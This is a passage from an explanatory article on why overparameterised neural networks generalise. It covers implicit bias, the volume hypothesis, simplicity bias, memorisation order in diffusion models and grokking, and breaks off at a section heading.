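The proven results for networks mostly cover small architectures and special data. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) reviews a result for two-layer networks trained on data whose true label is always the same, with some labels flipped at random. Overfitting is benign if the input dimension d is at least of the order of n² log n, where n is the number of training examples, but only tempered if d = 1. For 1,000 examples, ignoring constants, the condition for benign overfitting requires about seven million numbers per input, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Real networks may need far fewer, but this theorem does not cover them.

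How severe overfitting appears can also depend on the choice of loss. For two-layer networks with a single input and the smallest possible weights, the same review describes overfitting as tempered under absolute error and catastrophic under squared error. A few very tall spikes between training points can have little effect on the mean absolute error but dominate the mean squared error.

The effect of overfitting also depends on the match between the learner and the problem. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) studies linear regression in which the inputs vary far more in one direction than in any other. Overfitting can become catastrophic if the true weights have a component in that direction, and is tempered if they don't.

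A preference for short descriptions does not always ensure good generalisation either. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (2025) analyses a learner that minimises a penalty for its training errors plus λ times the length of the function's description. With λ fixed at 1 or more, overfitting on noisy labels is at worst tempered. If λ shrinks towards zero as the data grow, overfitting can be catastrophic. If λ grows in proportion to the number of examples, the learner can underfit so badly that it does no better than chance.

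Sun and Lin (2026), in *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, bound the gap for networks with one hidden layer without any term for the number of weights. They analyse a variant of gradient descent that looks for flat regions of the loss, though their theorem also allows ordinary gradient descent as a special case. Up to a constant, the expected gap after T training steps is at most

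r²/n + 1/T,

where r is the distance the weights must move from their starting values to reach a training loss of 1/T. If a certain linear approximation of the network separates the two classes with a fixed margin, r grows only logarithmically with T, and with T proportional to n the gap shrinks almost as fast as 1/n. Making the network wider does not loosen this guarantee.

However, the theorem requires the width to be at least of the order of r⁴. When labels are noisy, the gap of an interpolating network cannot fall below L*, so for long training runs r² must grow at least in proportion to n, and the required width at least in proportion to n². For 50,000 noisy examples, that would be about 2.5 billion hidden units, ignoring constants.

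There is still no formula for realistic networks like the one for linear regression. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) concludes that a complete theory of double descent "remains elusive" outside simple models. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect progress to come more from accurate predictions of average behaviour than from worst-case bounds. The linear regression formula is a prediction of this kind. It depends on the number of weights, but also on how the inputs vary, which inputs matter and which of the perfect fits the learning algorithm finds.

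## Why do trained networks usually do more than memorise?

The Inception network fitted random labels perfectly, so it could presumably have memorised the true labels too. Yet after training on the true labels, it classified 86 per cent of new images correctly. Researchers disagree about how much of this ability to generalise is due to the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), the architecture and the data.

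A model can fit its training data perfectly while its predictions at other inputs remain undetermined. Suppose the training inputs are −1, 0 and 1, the labels are also −1, 0 and 1, and the learner may use any cubic w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + w₃x³. Because x³ equals x at all three inputs, (1 − a)x + ax³ fits perfectly for every number a. Its prediction at x = 2 is 2 + 6a, which can be any number, so something other than the data has to determine a.

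### Gradient descent and the smallest-norm fit

For models like this one, we can prove which fit gradient descent reaches. Let the output be w·x, a weighted sum of p input numbers (1, x, x² and x³ for the cubic). Suppose the n training examples have linearly independent inputs, and p is larger than n. Gradient descent starts from zero weights and minimises the average squared loss.

1. The gradient of (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² is 2(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, a multiple of the training input xᵢ. Every step therefore adds a combination of training inputs to the weights. Since the weights start at zero, they always remain such a combination.
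2. Each step multiplies the list of n training errors by the matrix I − (2η/n)XXᵀ, where η is the step size and the rows of X are the training inputs. Because the inputs are independent, this matrix shrinks every list of errors if η is small enough. The training loss goes to zero, and the weights approach some perfect fit w*.
3. Let w′ be any other perfect fit. Both give the same outputs on the training inputs, so w′ − w* is perpendicular to every xᵢ, and therefore also to w*, which is a combination of them. By Pythagoras, ‖w′‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖w′ − w*‖², so w′ has the larger norm.

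In the toy problem, the squared norm (1 − a)² + a² is smallest at a = 1/2. Gradient descent ends at 0.5x + 0.5x³ and predicts 5 at x = 2. The code has no term that favours small weights, so the preference for them is an implicit bias. It depends on the starting point because, by the same argument, gradient descent from any other start ends at the perfect fit closest to that start.

Most people would have drawn a straight line through the three points. Gradient descent nearly does so if we change the units of one input, supplying x³/10 instead of x³. The learner can still compute exactly the same functions, but it needs a weight ten times as large to include the same amount of x³. The squared norm becomes (1 − a)² + 100a², which is smallest at a = 1/101, and the prediction at x = 2 drops to about 2.06. This is a great improvement if the true rule is f(x) = x, but the first fit was better if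 the true rule is x³, which equals 8 at x = 2.

### What carries over to networks

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive if the prediction is right and grows with the network's confidence. This loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing after the network has fitted every example. An example with a margin of 10 then contributes about 22,000 times as much loss as one with a margin of 20, so the examples closest to the boundary determine almost all of each gradient descent update. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent approaches the one that keeps the nearest training points as far from the boundary as possible. *Neural Expansion* (2026) cites a partial extension by Lyu and Li to homogeneous networks, whose output grows by a fixed power when all the weights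 grow together. In these networks, gradient descent keeps increasing a smoothed version of the smallest margin, but it may not reach the largest possible margin.

*An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists results showing that gradient descent on linear networks, which have layers but no activation function, tends towards matrices of low rank. In such a matrix, every row is a combination of a few patterns. Take a table with rows (1, 2) and (2, ?). If its rank is one, the second row is twice the first and the missing number is 4. If gradient descent adjusted the four entries separately, it would leave the missing one at zero, because no training example involves it. If the table is the product of two weight matrices, the entries share weights, so fitting the known entries also changes the missing one.

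Gradient descent with large steps also avoids sharp minima. If the loss near a minimum is ½cw², each step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηc. When the curvature c exceeds 2/η, w grows in magnitude with every step, so training can't converge to that minimum.

It is unclear how much of the success of ordinary networks these results explain. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) says that most of them cover one case at a time, and that many assume that training converges. A survey, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), still offered only the hope that such work would "eventually shed light on the mystery of generalization". Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, add that networks generalise under many combinations of optimiser and loss, so a preference specific to one combination may not be the main reason they generalise.

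### Counting weights and counting functions

Perhaps most weight settings that fit the training data also generalise, so the optimiser does not need to favour the ones that do. This can be true even though most *functions* that fit the data fail on new inputs, as an earlier section showed.

A single threshold unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is small enough for us to check every weight setting. Each input is 0 or 1, and the unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 weight settings. There are 16 ways to assign outputs to the four possible inputs.

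| Function | Weight settings that compute it |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| Eleven others, including AND and OR | 1 each |
| The remaining three, including "exactly one input is 1" | none |

Suppose the training data give the label 0 for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Two functions fit these data, "always 0" and AND, and they disagree about (1, 1). A learner that picks one of the two functions at random predicts 0 for (1, 1) with probability 1/2, while one that picks at random among the weight settings that fit the data predicts 0 with probability 12/13.

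In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued that in deep networks the parameter-function map, their name for the rule that assigns a function to each weight setting, strongly favours simple functions. The theory they drew on describes what form such a bias takes if it exists but does not prove that a map has one, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

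*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on functions of seven binary inputs. There are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ such functions. The team drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times, and measured the complexity K of a function by how far a standard compression method could shorten the list of its 128 outputs. The probability that the network computed a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−K). Since the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, the network was about equally likely to compute a function at each level of complexity. By contrast, a function picked at random from all 2¹²⁸ is almost always close to the maximum complexity.

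Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias by drawing the weights from a wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this no longer offset the huge number of complex ones. They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the rest. When the true function was simple, the version with the weaker bias generalised much worse. Both did badly when the true function was very complex. A learner that chose uniformly at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

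The spread of the starting weights also affects how gradient descent proceeds, so this comparison does not completely isolate the architecture's effect. However, Mingard and colleagues used randomly drawn weights to predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be, and the predictions matched the main trends.

### One small network inside a large one

Random weights might favour simple functions because a large network can compute the same function as a small one with an enormous number of different weight settings. Suppose a ReLU network with 10 units per layer computes the true function. A network with 1,000 units per layer can copy it with 10 units in each layer and switch off the other 990 by giving them negative constants and no input from the working units. Of the million weights between two layers, the 10,000 that leave working units must then have particular values. The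 990,000 that leave switched-off units can have any values because they multiply zeros.

This leads to a guarantee much like the one for finite classes. Assume each weight has q possible values and copying the small network fixes C weights.

1. At least a fraction q^(−C) of all weight settings compute the true function, so they fit any training set without noise.
2. A setting with a population loss above ε fits n random examples with a probability of at most e^(−εn). On average, then, at most a fraction e^(−εn) of all settings are bad and fit.
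3. A randomly chosen fitting setting is therefore bad with a probability of at most e^(−εn)·q^C. Setting this equal to δ gives ε = (C ln q + ln(1/δ))/n.

With ten layers, C is about 100,000, while the large network has about ten million weights. If each weight has 16 possible values, the bound falls below 100 per cent at around 280,000 examples. It would take 28 million if the bound used the total number of weights instead of C. The bound holds even if nobody knows the small network's size or what it looks like, and the random fit does not have to contain a recognisable copy of it.

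Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2024 for weights with a fixed list of possible values. Real-valued weights cause a difficulty, because settings in which some weights have exact values make up none of the volume. Madhow and Wang solve this by letting each of those weights vary within a small interval, which works if the small network's output changes little when its weights do. Their theorem covers a random fit from a ReLU network of width W and depth D, with weights between −M and M. If a network of width w and depth d matches the true function closely, the chance that the random fit is noticeably wrong on a new input is at most of the order of

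w·d·W·D / n,

up to logarithmic factors and the number of inputs and outputs. The VC dimension of the large network, on which a classical bound would depend, is of the order of W²D².

The analysis also covers the case where an adversary corrupts m of the n labels, which the random network must then fit. The proof adds a small device that produces a narrow spike at each corrupted example. If a fixed share q of labels is wrong, the error bound for a network of width W is roughly W·q, so for a network 1,000 units wide the bound is useful only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong. The bound also loosens slowly as n grows.

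The theorem is good evidence that random fits can still be useful when a network is much larger than necessary. It does not explain why larger networks often do better, because its bound rises with both width and depth.

### Drawing fitting networks at random

In 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tested the idea directly with a method they called Guess and Check. They drew random weights repeatedly and kept only the networks that fit all the training data. These networks seemed to generalise about as well as trained ones. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that don't.

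Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. Chiang's team had started gradient descent from unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. These weights make the network's outputs so large that the loss almost vanishes as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly, and training practically stops. Peleg and Hein repeated the test on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, with 2,000 small convolutional networks for each method.

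| How the networks came to fit the 16 images | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random draws | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent from standard starting weights | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights makes no difference to random draws, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number leaves a ReLU network's classifications unchanged. With suitable initialisation, gradient descent cut the error rate from about 17 to 4 per cent, so it has a useful bias of its own. But the random networks also had a far lower error rate than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and gradient descent can't explain that.

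Such experiments have to be tiny, because a random function fits 16 binary labels on average once in 65,536 tries, and 32 labels once in about four billion. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) got past this limit with the Wang–Landau algorithm from physics. The algorithm moves through the weight settings, keeps a score for every combination of training and test accuracy, and avoids combinations it has visited often. The final scores show how many settings have each combination, including combinations that random guessing would never find.

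They applied it to three small networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1, with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from ten categories. The advantage of gradient descent over random fits generally shrank as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues suggest that this explains why Peleg and Hein, who used at most 32 examples, disagreed with a physics-style study that supported the volume hypothesis on larger datasets. The trend is consistent with the counting argument above, since each extra example eliminates a further share of the bad settings. However, 600 images is still a small training set, and ordinary networks do not have binary weights.

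*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) also tests its theorem on deep linear networks, using labels generated by another network of the same kind. The theorem gives a number of training examples that should be enough for a randomly drawn network that fits them to generalise. The test losses of 1,000 randomly drawn networks with near-perfect fits were consistent with the theorem.

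### Do width and depth matter?

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that random fits can be much worse than trained ones. It studies matrix factorisation, in which the learner reconstructs a low-rank matrix from a few measurements, much like filling in the table's missing number. The learned matrix is a product of d weight matrices with k hidden units between them, and the network may or may not have an activation function.

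As the width k grows, weights drawn at random from those that fit the data come to generalise no better than weights drawn without looking at the data. When k is large, each entry of the matrix product is a sum of many random terms, so the entries behave like independent normal random numbers. Knowing three numbers in the table therefore doesn't help predict the fourth. With normally distributed weights, the difference from chance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. Gradient descent from small starting weights, by contrast, provably recovers the matrix for two layers without an activation function, given suitable measurements.

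Greater depth, unlike greater width, improves random fits. When many random matrices are multiplied together, one direction dominates, so the product is close to a matrix of rank one. If the true matrix also has rank one, the probability that a random fit fails is at most of the order of 1/d. The proof assumes that the network has no activation function and that its weights are rescaled to keep the product at a fixed size. In experiments on 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements, random fits got worse with width and better with depth, as predicted.

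These findings do not line up neatly with the others.

| Study | Effect of more width | Effect of more depth |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, image classifiers | Gradient descent improves, random fits hardly change | Both get worse |
| Alexander and colleagues, matrix factorisation | Random fits fall to chance, gradient descent stays good | Random fits improve |
| Madhow and Wang, ReLU networks | Upper limit on the error of random fits rises | Upper limit rises |

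The two theoretical results are compatible. Alexander and colleagues hold the data fixed while the width goes to infinity, and in that limit Madhow and Wang's bound exceeds 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. The width theorem also requires an odd activation, meaning σ(−z) = −σ(z), which rules out the ReLU and with it the trick of switching units off.

The experiments are harder to reconcile on depth. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, because random and trained networks responded alike, but they do not claim that depth always hurts. Alexander and colleagues suspect that something else in those experiments caused the decline. On width, both teams found that gradient descent does something random sampling can't, which is probably the clearest evidence that the optimiser matters.

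### Why the data need structure

Neither explanation works for arbitrary data. In the threshold example, random weights favour "always 0" over AND by twelve to one, which helps if the true function is "always 0" but hurts if it is AND. The error of the smallest-norm fit to the three points was also large or small depending on the true rule. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that any preference that helps on some problems must hurt on others.

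In *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) prove what conditions data must meet for networks that fit every training label to generalise. They consider two classes, with inputs from different classes at least some positive distance c apart. A finite number of small balls can then cover all possible inputs without any ball containing both classes, and a network that classifies every ball correctly fits any training set drawn from that data distribution. So for each such distribution, there is a smallest number of weights, K, that is enough to fit training sets of every size.

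With K² examples, up to logarithmic factors, every network that has at most K weights and fits the data also generalises. For K = 1,000, this means around a million examples, ignoring constants. There is a nearly matching lower limit on the number of examples. For some data sources, however, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. No algorithm can find networks this small in polynomial time unless P = NP.

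The same paper proves that fitting alone is not enough, even for well-separated classes:

- For almost any such source, some network with about √n weights fits all n training examples and fails to generalise. The digit-packing network described earlier has about this many weights.
- If a method only ever builds networks up to some fixed width, there is a source on which their accuracy never exceeds 51 per cent, however much data they fit.

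Yu and colleagues also give a fast method that generalises once the training set is large enough for the source. Its networks have on the order of n² weights per input number, far more than they need to fit the data. These networks are constructed, and the theorems do not show whether gradient descent finds fits that generalise or fits that don't. They do show that the same source can have both kinds, so structure in the data is necessary for generalisation but not sufficient.

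### Wilson's soft preference for simplicity

Wilson combines these ideas in a single account. A restriction bias removes functions from the hypothesis class, as when an engineer allows only straight lines. A soft inductive bias keeps every function available but prefers some to others when they fit the data equally well. Wilson argues that a very flexible class with a soft preference for simple functions is enough to reproduce good generalisation, perfect fits to noise and double descent, and that all three also occur in models much simpler than deep networks.

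In Wilson's penalised polynomials, described earlier, the penalty on the coefficient wⱼ of xʲ can be γʲwⱼ², where γ is greater than 1. For the three training points above and γ = 10, the penalty on (1 − a)x + ax³ is 10(1 − a)² + 1,000a². It is smallest at a = 1/101, which is the fit that gradient descent found when we supplied x³/10. A designed penalty and a bias that comes from the choice of units can therefore have the same effect. A textbook finding is that a Bayesian comparison favours polynomials of medium degree. Wilson attributes this to a prior that treats all coefficients alike. With a prior that favours low powers of x, the comparison can favour a polynomial of any degree.

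Soft preferences can also replace strict rules in networks. Wilson cites work on a network with only a preference for treating rotated molecules alike. It did about as well as a network with this symmetry built in, and much better when the data had only an approximate symmetry or none. After training, vision transformers can respond more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks. Convolutional networks are designed to guarantee this consistency, but sampling errors inside the network prevent it.

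### Is this Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, and several researchers present the new accounts as a form of it. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that networks may be biased towards simple functions, but they object to the further claim that this bias is good for generalisation. In the classical theory, "simple" describes a class of functions, and a theorem connects a class's low capacity to a small generalisation gap. In the new accounts, it describes a single function with a small norm or a short description, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for this sense of the word. They think the name "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption look like an established principle.

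The cubic example illustrates part of their case. If the simplest fit is the one with the smallest norm, the choice of units determines whether that is 0.5x + 0.5x³, which predicts 5, or the nearly straight line, which predicts 2.06. Description length has the same problem, because a different coding scheme can make a long description short.

Wilson can reply that his bound, which uses a weight P(h) for each function h, is a theorem about single functions and holds whether or not the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that the bound is tight only when functions that fit the data also compress well under the chosen weights, which depends on the problem. They also question whether the bound is a new explanation, since it is essentially a classical method that trades fit against complexity.

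Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. A compression bound can certify that a particular network generalises, but it doesn't explain why a compressible network fitted the data.

It also seems unreasonable to demand a theorem without assumptions. If a learner fits every training set perfectly, its generalisation gap equals its population loss. Guaranteeing a small gap on every problem would then mean guaranteeing low loss on every problem, which the no-free-lunch theorems rule out. The classical theory avoids this only because a learner restricted to a simple class sometimes fails to fit the data. Madhow and Wang's theorem, which explicitly assumes that some small network comes close to the true function, is about as much as one could hope for.

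Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several possible explanations for why such an assumption holds for real data, without endorsing any. One is that the world is simple, but they find this too sweeping to explain much. Another is that people produce simple patterns when they select, label and standardise data, although this applies less to text that developers collect unaltered from the internet.

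The preference that helps a network generalise may depend on the kind of data. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs have statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Damien Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but not for other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. If they are right, the reason networks generalise from photographs may not apply to medical records or bank transactions.

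## Do networks learn the pattern first and memorise later?

A network that ends training with every label memorised may have learned a much better function earlier. In early stopping, engineers track the validation loss during training and keep the weights from the point where it was lowest. This helps only if gradient descent fits the patterns that examples share before it fits individual labels, so that the saved weights keep the patterns and leave out most of the memorising. Training usually follows that order for photographs, even with many wrong labels, but small networks that learn arithmetic can memorise first and learn the pattern later.

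### Why shared patterns come first

Suppose soft papayas are tasty and firm ones are not, but 200 of the 1,000 labels in the training set are wrong. Let +1 mean soft or tasty, and −1 mean firm or not tasty. A model predicts u·s + vᵢ for papaya i, where s is its softness, u is a weight shared by all papayas and vᵢ is a weight used only for papaya i. All weights start at zero, and gradient descent minimises the average squared loss with a step size of 0.05.

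In the first step, 800 papayas raise u and 200 lower it, so it rises to 0.06. Only one papaya affects each vᵢ, which changes by 0.0001. After 40 steps, u is within 2 per cent of its final value of about 0.6, and the model gives the true answer for every papaya, including the 200 with wrong labels. The individual weights take about 4,700 steps to grow large enough to reproduce the wrong labels. With 10,000 papayas and the same share of errors, u still takes 40 steps, but the individual weights take 47,000, because each papaya now contributes only a ten-thousandth of the average loss.

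Memorising does not worsen this model's predictions for new papayas, because the individual weights affect only the predictions for the memorised ones. In a real network, the weights that store one example also affect the predictions for others, so the test loss can rise.

Litman and Guo prove a more general version for training on random batches. Over a training time T, with steps of size η and b examples per batch, a shared pattern moves the test predictions by an amount proportional to T. Label noise moves them by at most the order of

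T/√n + √(ηT/b).

The first term is what remains after the effects of n arbitrary labels have mostly cancelled. The second comes from the random choice of batches, whose effects add up like a random walk. The theorem assumes that replacing a couple of training examples barely changes the gradient. The first term also grows with T, so the theorem doesn't rule out memorisation in a long training run.

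The same reasoning suggests that networks should fit smooth functions first. A smooth, or low-frequency, function changes slowly between nearby inputs, so neighbouring examples push the weights the same way. Fitting one wrong label among many right ones takes a narrow spike, which requires high frequencies. Nasim Rahaman and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks learn low-frequency functions faster, an effect known as spectral bias. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that spectral bias explains why image generators take so long to start copying their training images.

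### Experiments with wrong labels

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested whether networks learn the pattern before they memorise. They replaced between 20 and 80 per cent of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks reached high accuracy on the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. The boundaries between categories also became more complex, and a growing share of images lay so close to a boundary that a change too small for people to notice would switch the predicted category.

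In another experiment, they trained 100 networks for a single epoch from different random starts and recorded how often each of 1,000 examples was misclassified. With real data, the networks consistently classified many examples correctly and others incorrectly. When random noise replaced the images, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would predict. If a network stored examples one by one, they would all be about equally hard to learn, so the easy ones are evidence of a shared pattern.

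Arpit and colleagues also found that regularisation, especially dropout, can considerably slow the fitting of random labels even where it doesn't prevent it, with little effect on the best validation accuracy for real labels. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) compared what different networks had learned and memorised, and concluded that they have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize".

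Later work found the same order in language models. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained them on data with some wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. At first, the models gave correct sums for these examples about as often as for new problems. Later, they started to reproduce the wrong answers. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) also describes early behaviour as mostly general knowledge, with a gradual shift towards memorisation and no clear boundary between the two.

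### Diffusion models: good images first, copies later

Image generators provide the clearest recent evidence, because a generator that has memorised its training data produces recognisable copies. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

For any training set, there is an explicit formula for the denoiser with the lowest possible training loss. Given a noisy image y, this denoiser returns a weighted average of the training images xᵢ, with weights proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²), where σ is the noise level. Suppose the "images" are single numbers and the training set contains only 0 and 1. Given y = 0.6, the denoiser returns 0.525 if σ = 1, but 0.99995 if σ = 0.1. At low noise it returns almost exactly the nearest training example, so generation ends with a copy of a training image. A perfect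 fit is harmful here, unlike in benign overfitting. But at low noise the denoiser's output changes abruptly from 0 to 1 around y = 0.5, and spectral bias makes such steep functions slow to learn.

Bonnaire and colleagues measured how long image-generating networks train before they start to copy their training images. They trained networks with 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs there were. Copies started to appear after about 300 steps per photograph, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 photographs and 1.2 million for 4,096. With 32,768 photographs, the test loss was still close to the training loss after 11 million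 steps.

By the same rule, a network trained on fewer than about 330 photographs would start copying them before its images were good, so early stopping could not help. With larger sets, the test loss starts to rise some time before copies appear, so the rise is a useful warning.

With a larger training set, each photograph also appears less often in a given number of steps. To rule this out as the cause, the researchers repeated the experiment using the whole dataset in every step, and the time before copying still grew in proportion to the number of photographs. The papaya model behaves the same way. Doubling the network's width halved both the time before it produced good images and the time before it started copying. If there are too many photographs for the network to memorise, copying should never start, however long training lasts.

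These experiments used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whereas most diffusion models train with Adam. On artificial data, Adam also produced two separate times, though both came much earlier. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also found a memorisation time proportional to dataset size, using artificial data with a hierarchy of rules.

### Two networks, no shared data, the same images

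In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues compared pairs of networks trained on separate sets of faces. Each network had 7.6 million weights, and the two networks in a pair generated images from the same starting noise.

| Faces in each training set | What the two networks generated |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of their own training images |
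| 1,000 | Distorted versions of training images |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical new faces, unlike those in either training set |

This is stronger evidence than a small gap between training and test loss, because very different functions can have the same gap. With 100,000 faces, the choice of training images hardly mattered any more, though the two networks occasionally produced different faces from the same noise. Each network trained for 1,000 epochs, so the experiment does not show whether much longer training would have led to copying.

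Two networks could also agree because they share the same mistakes. To check how well the networks' inductive bias suits photographs, Kadkhodaie and colleagues shuffled the pixels of all 100,000 faces in the same random way. The best possible denoiser would do equally well on these images, since it could undo the shuffling, but the trained network did much worse. They attribute its success on normal faces to a preference for patterns that oscillate along the contours of an image. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports this explanation for convolutional networks, but not for transformers.

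### Grokking: memorising first

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found that a network can memorise its training data first and learn the pattern later. They trained a small transformer on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap round at 97. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol. The network fitted the training equations almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do equally well on the rest. The validation loss rose from around step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell, so early stopping would have kept a network that did no better than chance on the unseen equations.

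They named this delayed improvement grokking. The delay was most extreme when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. When the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of the equations in a task about combining permutations, removing one percentage point increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With much larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rose more closely together. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the networks never generalised within the time allowed, even with 95 per cent of the equations.

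Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. Theirs was a one-layer transformer trained with weight decay on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible additions modulo 113. It added numbers by adding angles:

1. It turns a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, for a few whole numbers k.
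2. It combines these into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, using standard trigonometric identities.
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 when c is correct.

For 100 + 20, the correct answer is 7. Since 120 − 7 is 113, it gives a whole number of turns and a cosine of 1. With a single k, some wrong answers would score 0.998, so the network adds the scores for five values of k, and only the correct answer scores highly for all five. Removing any one of the five from the outputs made the loss much higher, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

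Nanda and colleagues removed these five components at different stages of training to see how much the network depended on them. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training examples and did not use the components. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, removing them increasingly harmed performance on the training examples, although the training and test losses hardly changed when the components were left in. From 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers disappeared and the test loss dropped sharply. The network had therefore learned the rule gradually, well before its test accuracy improved.

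### Why the network switches

A network that already fits every example can still lower its loss by making its outputs larger, and thus more confident. Weight decay works against this, because larger outputs usually require larger weights. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that the network therefore shifts towards whichever mechanism is most "efficient", meaning that it produces large outputs from small weights.

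In the papaya model, storing 1,000 labels in individual weights of ±1 gives a sum of squared weights of 1,000, while a shared weight of 1 fits any number of correct labels with a sum of 1. A complicated rule needs a larger sum. If it needed 300, memorising would give a smaller sum than the rule for fewer than 300 examples and a larger one for more. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size. For addition modulo 113, they estimate it at somewhat below 1,500 of the 12,769 pairs.

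The theory led them to look for two effects that nobody had reported. To test for the first, ungrokking, they trained networks on all the pairs until the networks had mastered addition, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below the critical size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, even though every training example was still correct. As they had predicted, the size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. The second effect, semi-grokking, is a late rise to only moderate test accuracy. It was clear in at least 6 of 200 runs near the critical size, one of which ended at 83 per cent. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) adds that larger models have a smaller critical size.

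Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because the million-step run by Power and colleagues used none. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent has a similar but slower effect.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found another reason weight decay often seems necessary. The usual loss converts a network's scores into probabilities with exponentials. Once the correct answer's score is 20 higher than a wrong answer's, the wrong answer adds only about 0.000000002 to a sum that starts at 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds this away. When this happens for every wrong answer, the computed loss is exactly zero and learning soon stops. Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, and networks then grokked without weight decay, while their weights grew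 substantially. When they instead removed the part of each update that only scales up the outputs, the networks generalised without the long delay.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also conclude that neither weight decay nor shrinking weights are essential. Their evidence is weaker, because the networks they show succeeding without weight decay learned partly from the outputs of another network that had already learned a similar task. With this help, networks generalised from 20 per cent of the pairs, while those without it failed even after 30,000 iterations. The critical size therefore depends partly on the training signal.

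When training does use weight decay, the size of the weights predicts well when a network will grok. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), varying the learning rate tenfold changed the time to grok by a factor of seven, but the norm of the weights when the networks grokked stayed between 48.7 and 49.1. Whether a network groks also depends on the strength of the decay. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks with 12,000 weights on addition modulo 10. The share that grokked was 20 per cent without weight decay, 90 per cent at a strength of 0.1, and zero at 1.0, where the penalty prevented learning. The best strength varies between set-ups. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the best value for a transformer trained with AdamW was 5,000 times the best value for a simpler network trained with stochastic gradient descent.

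### What decides the order

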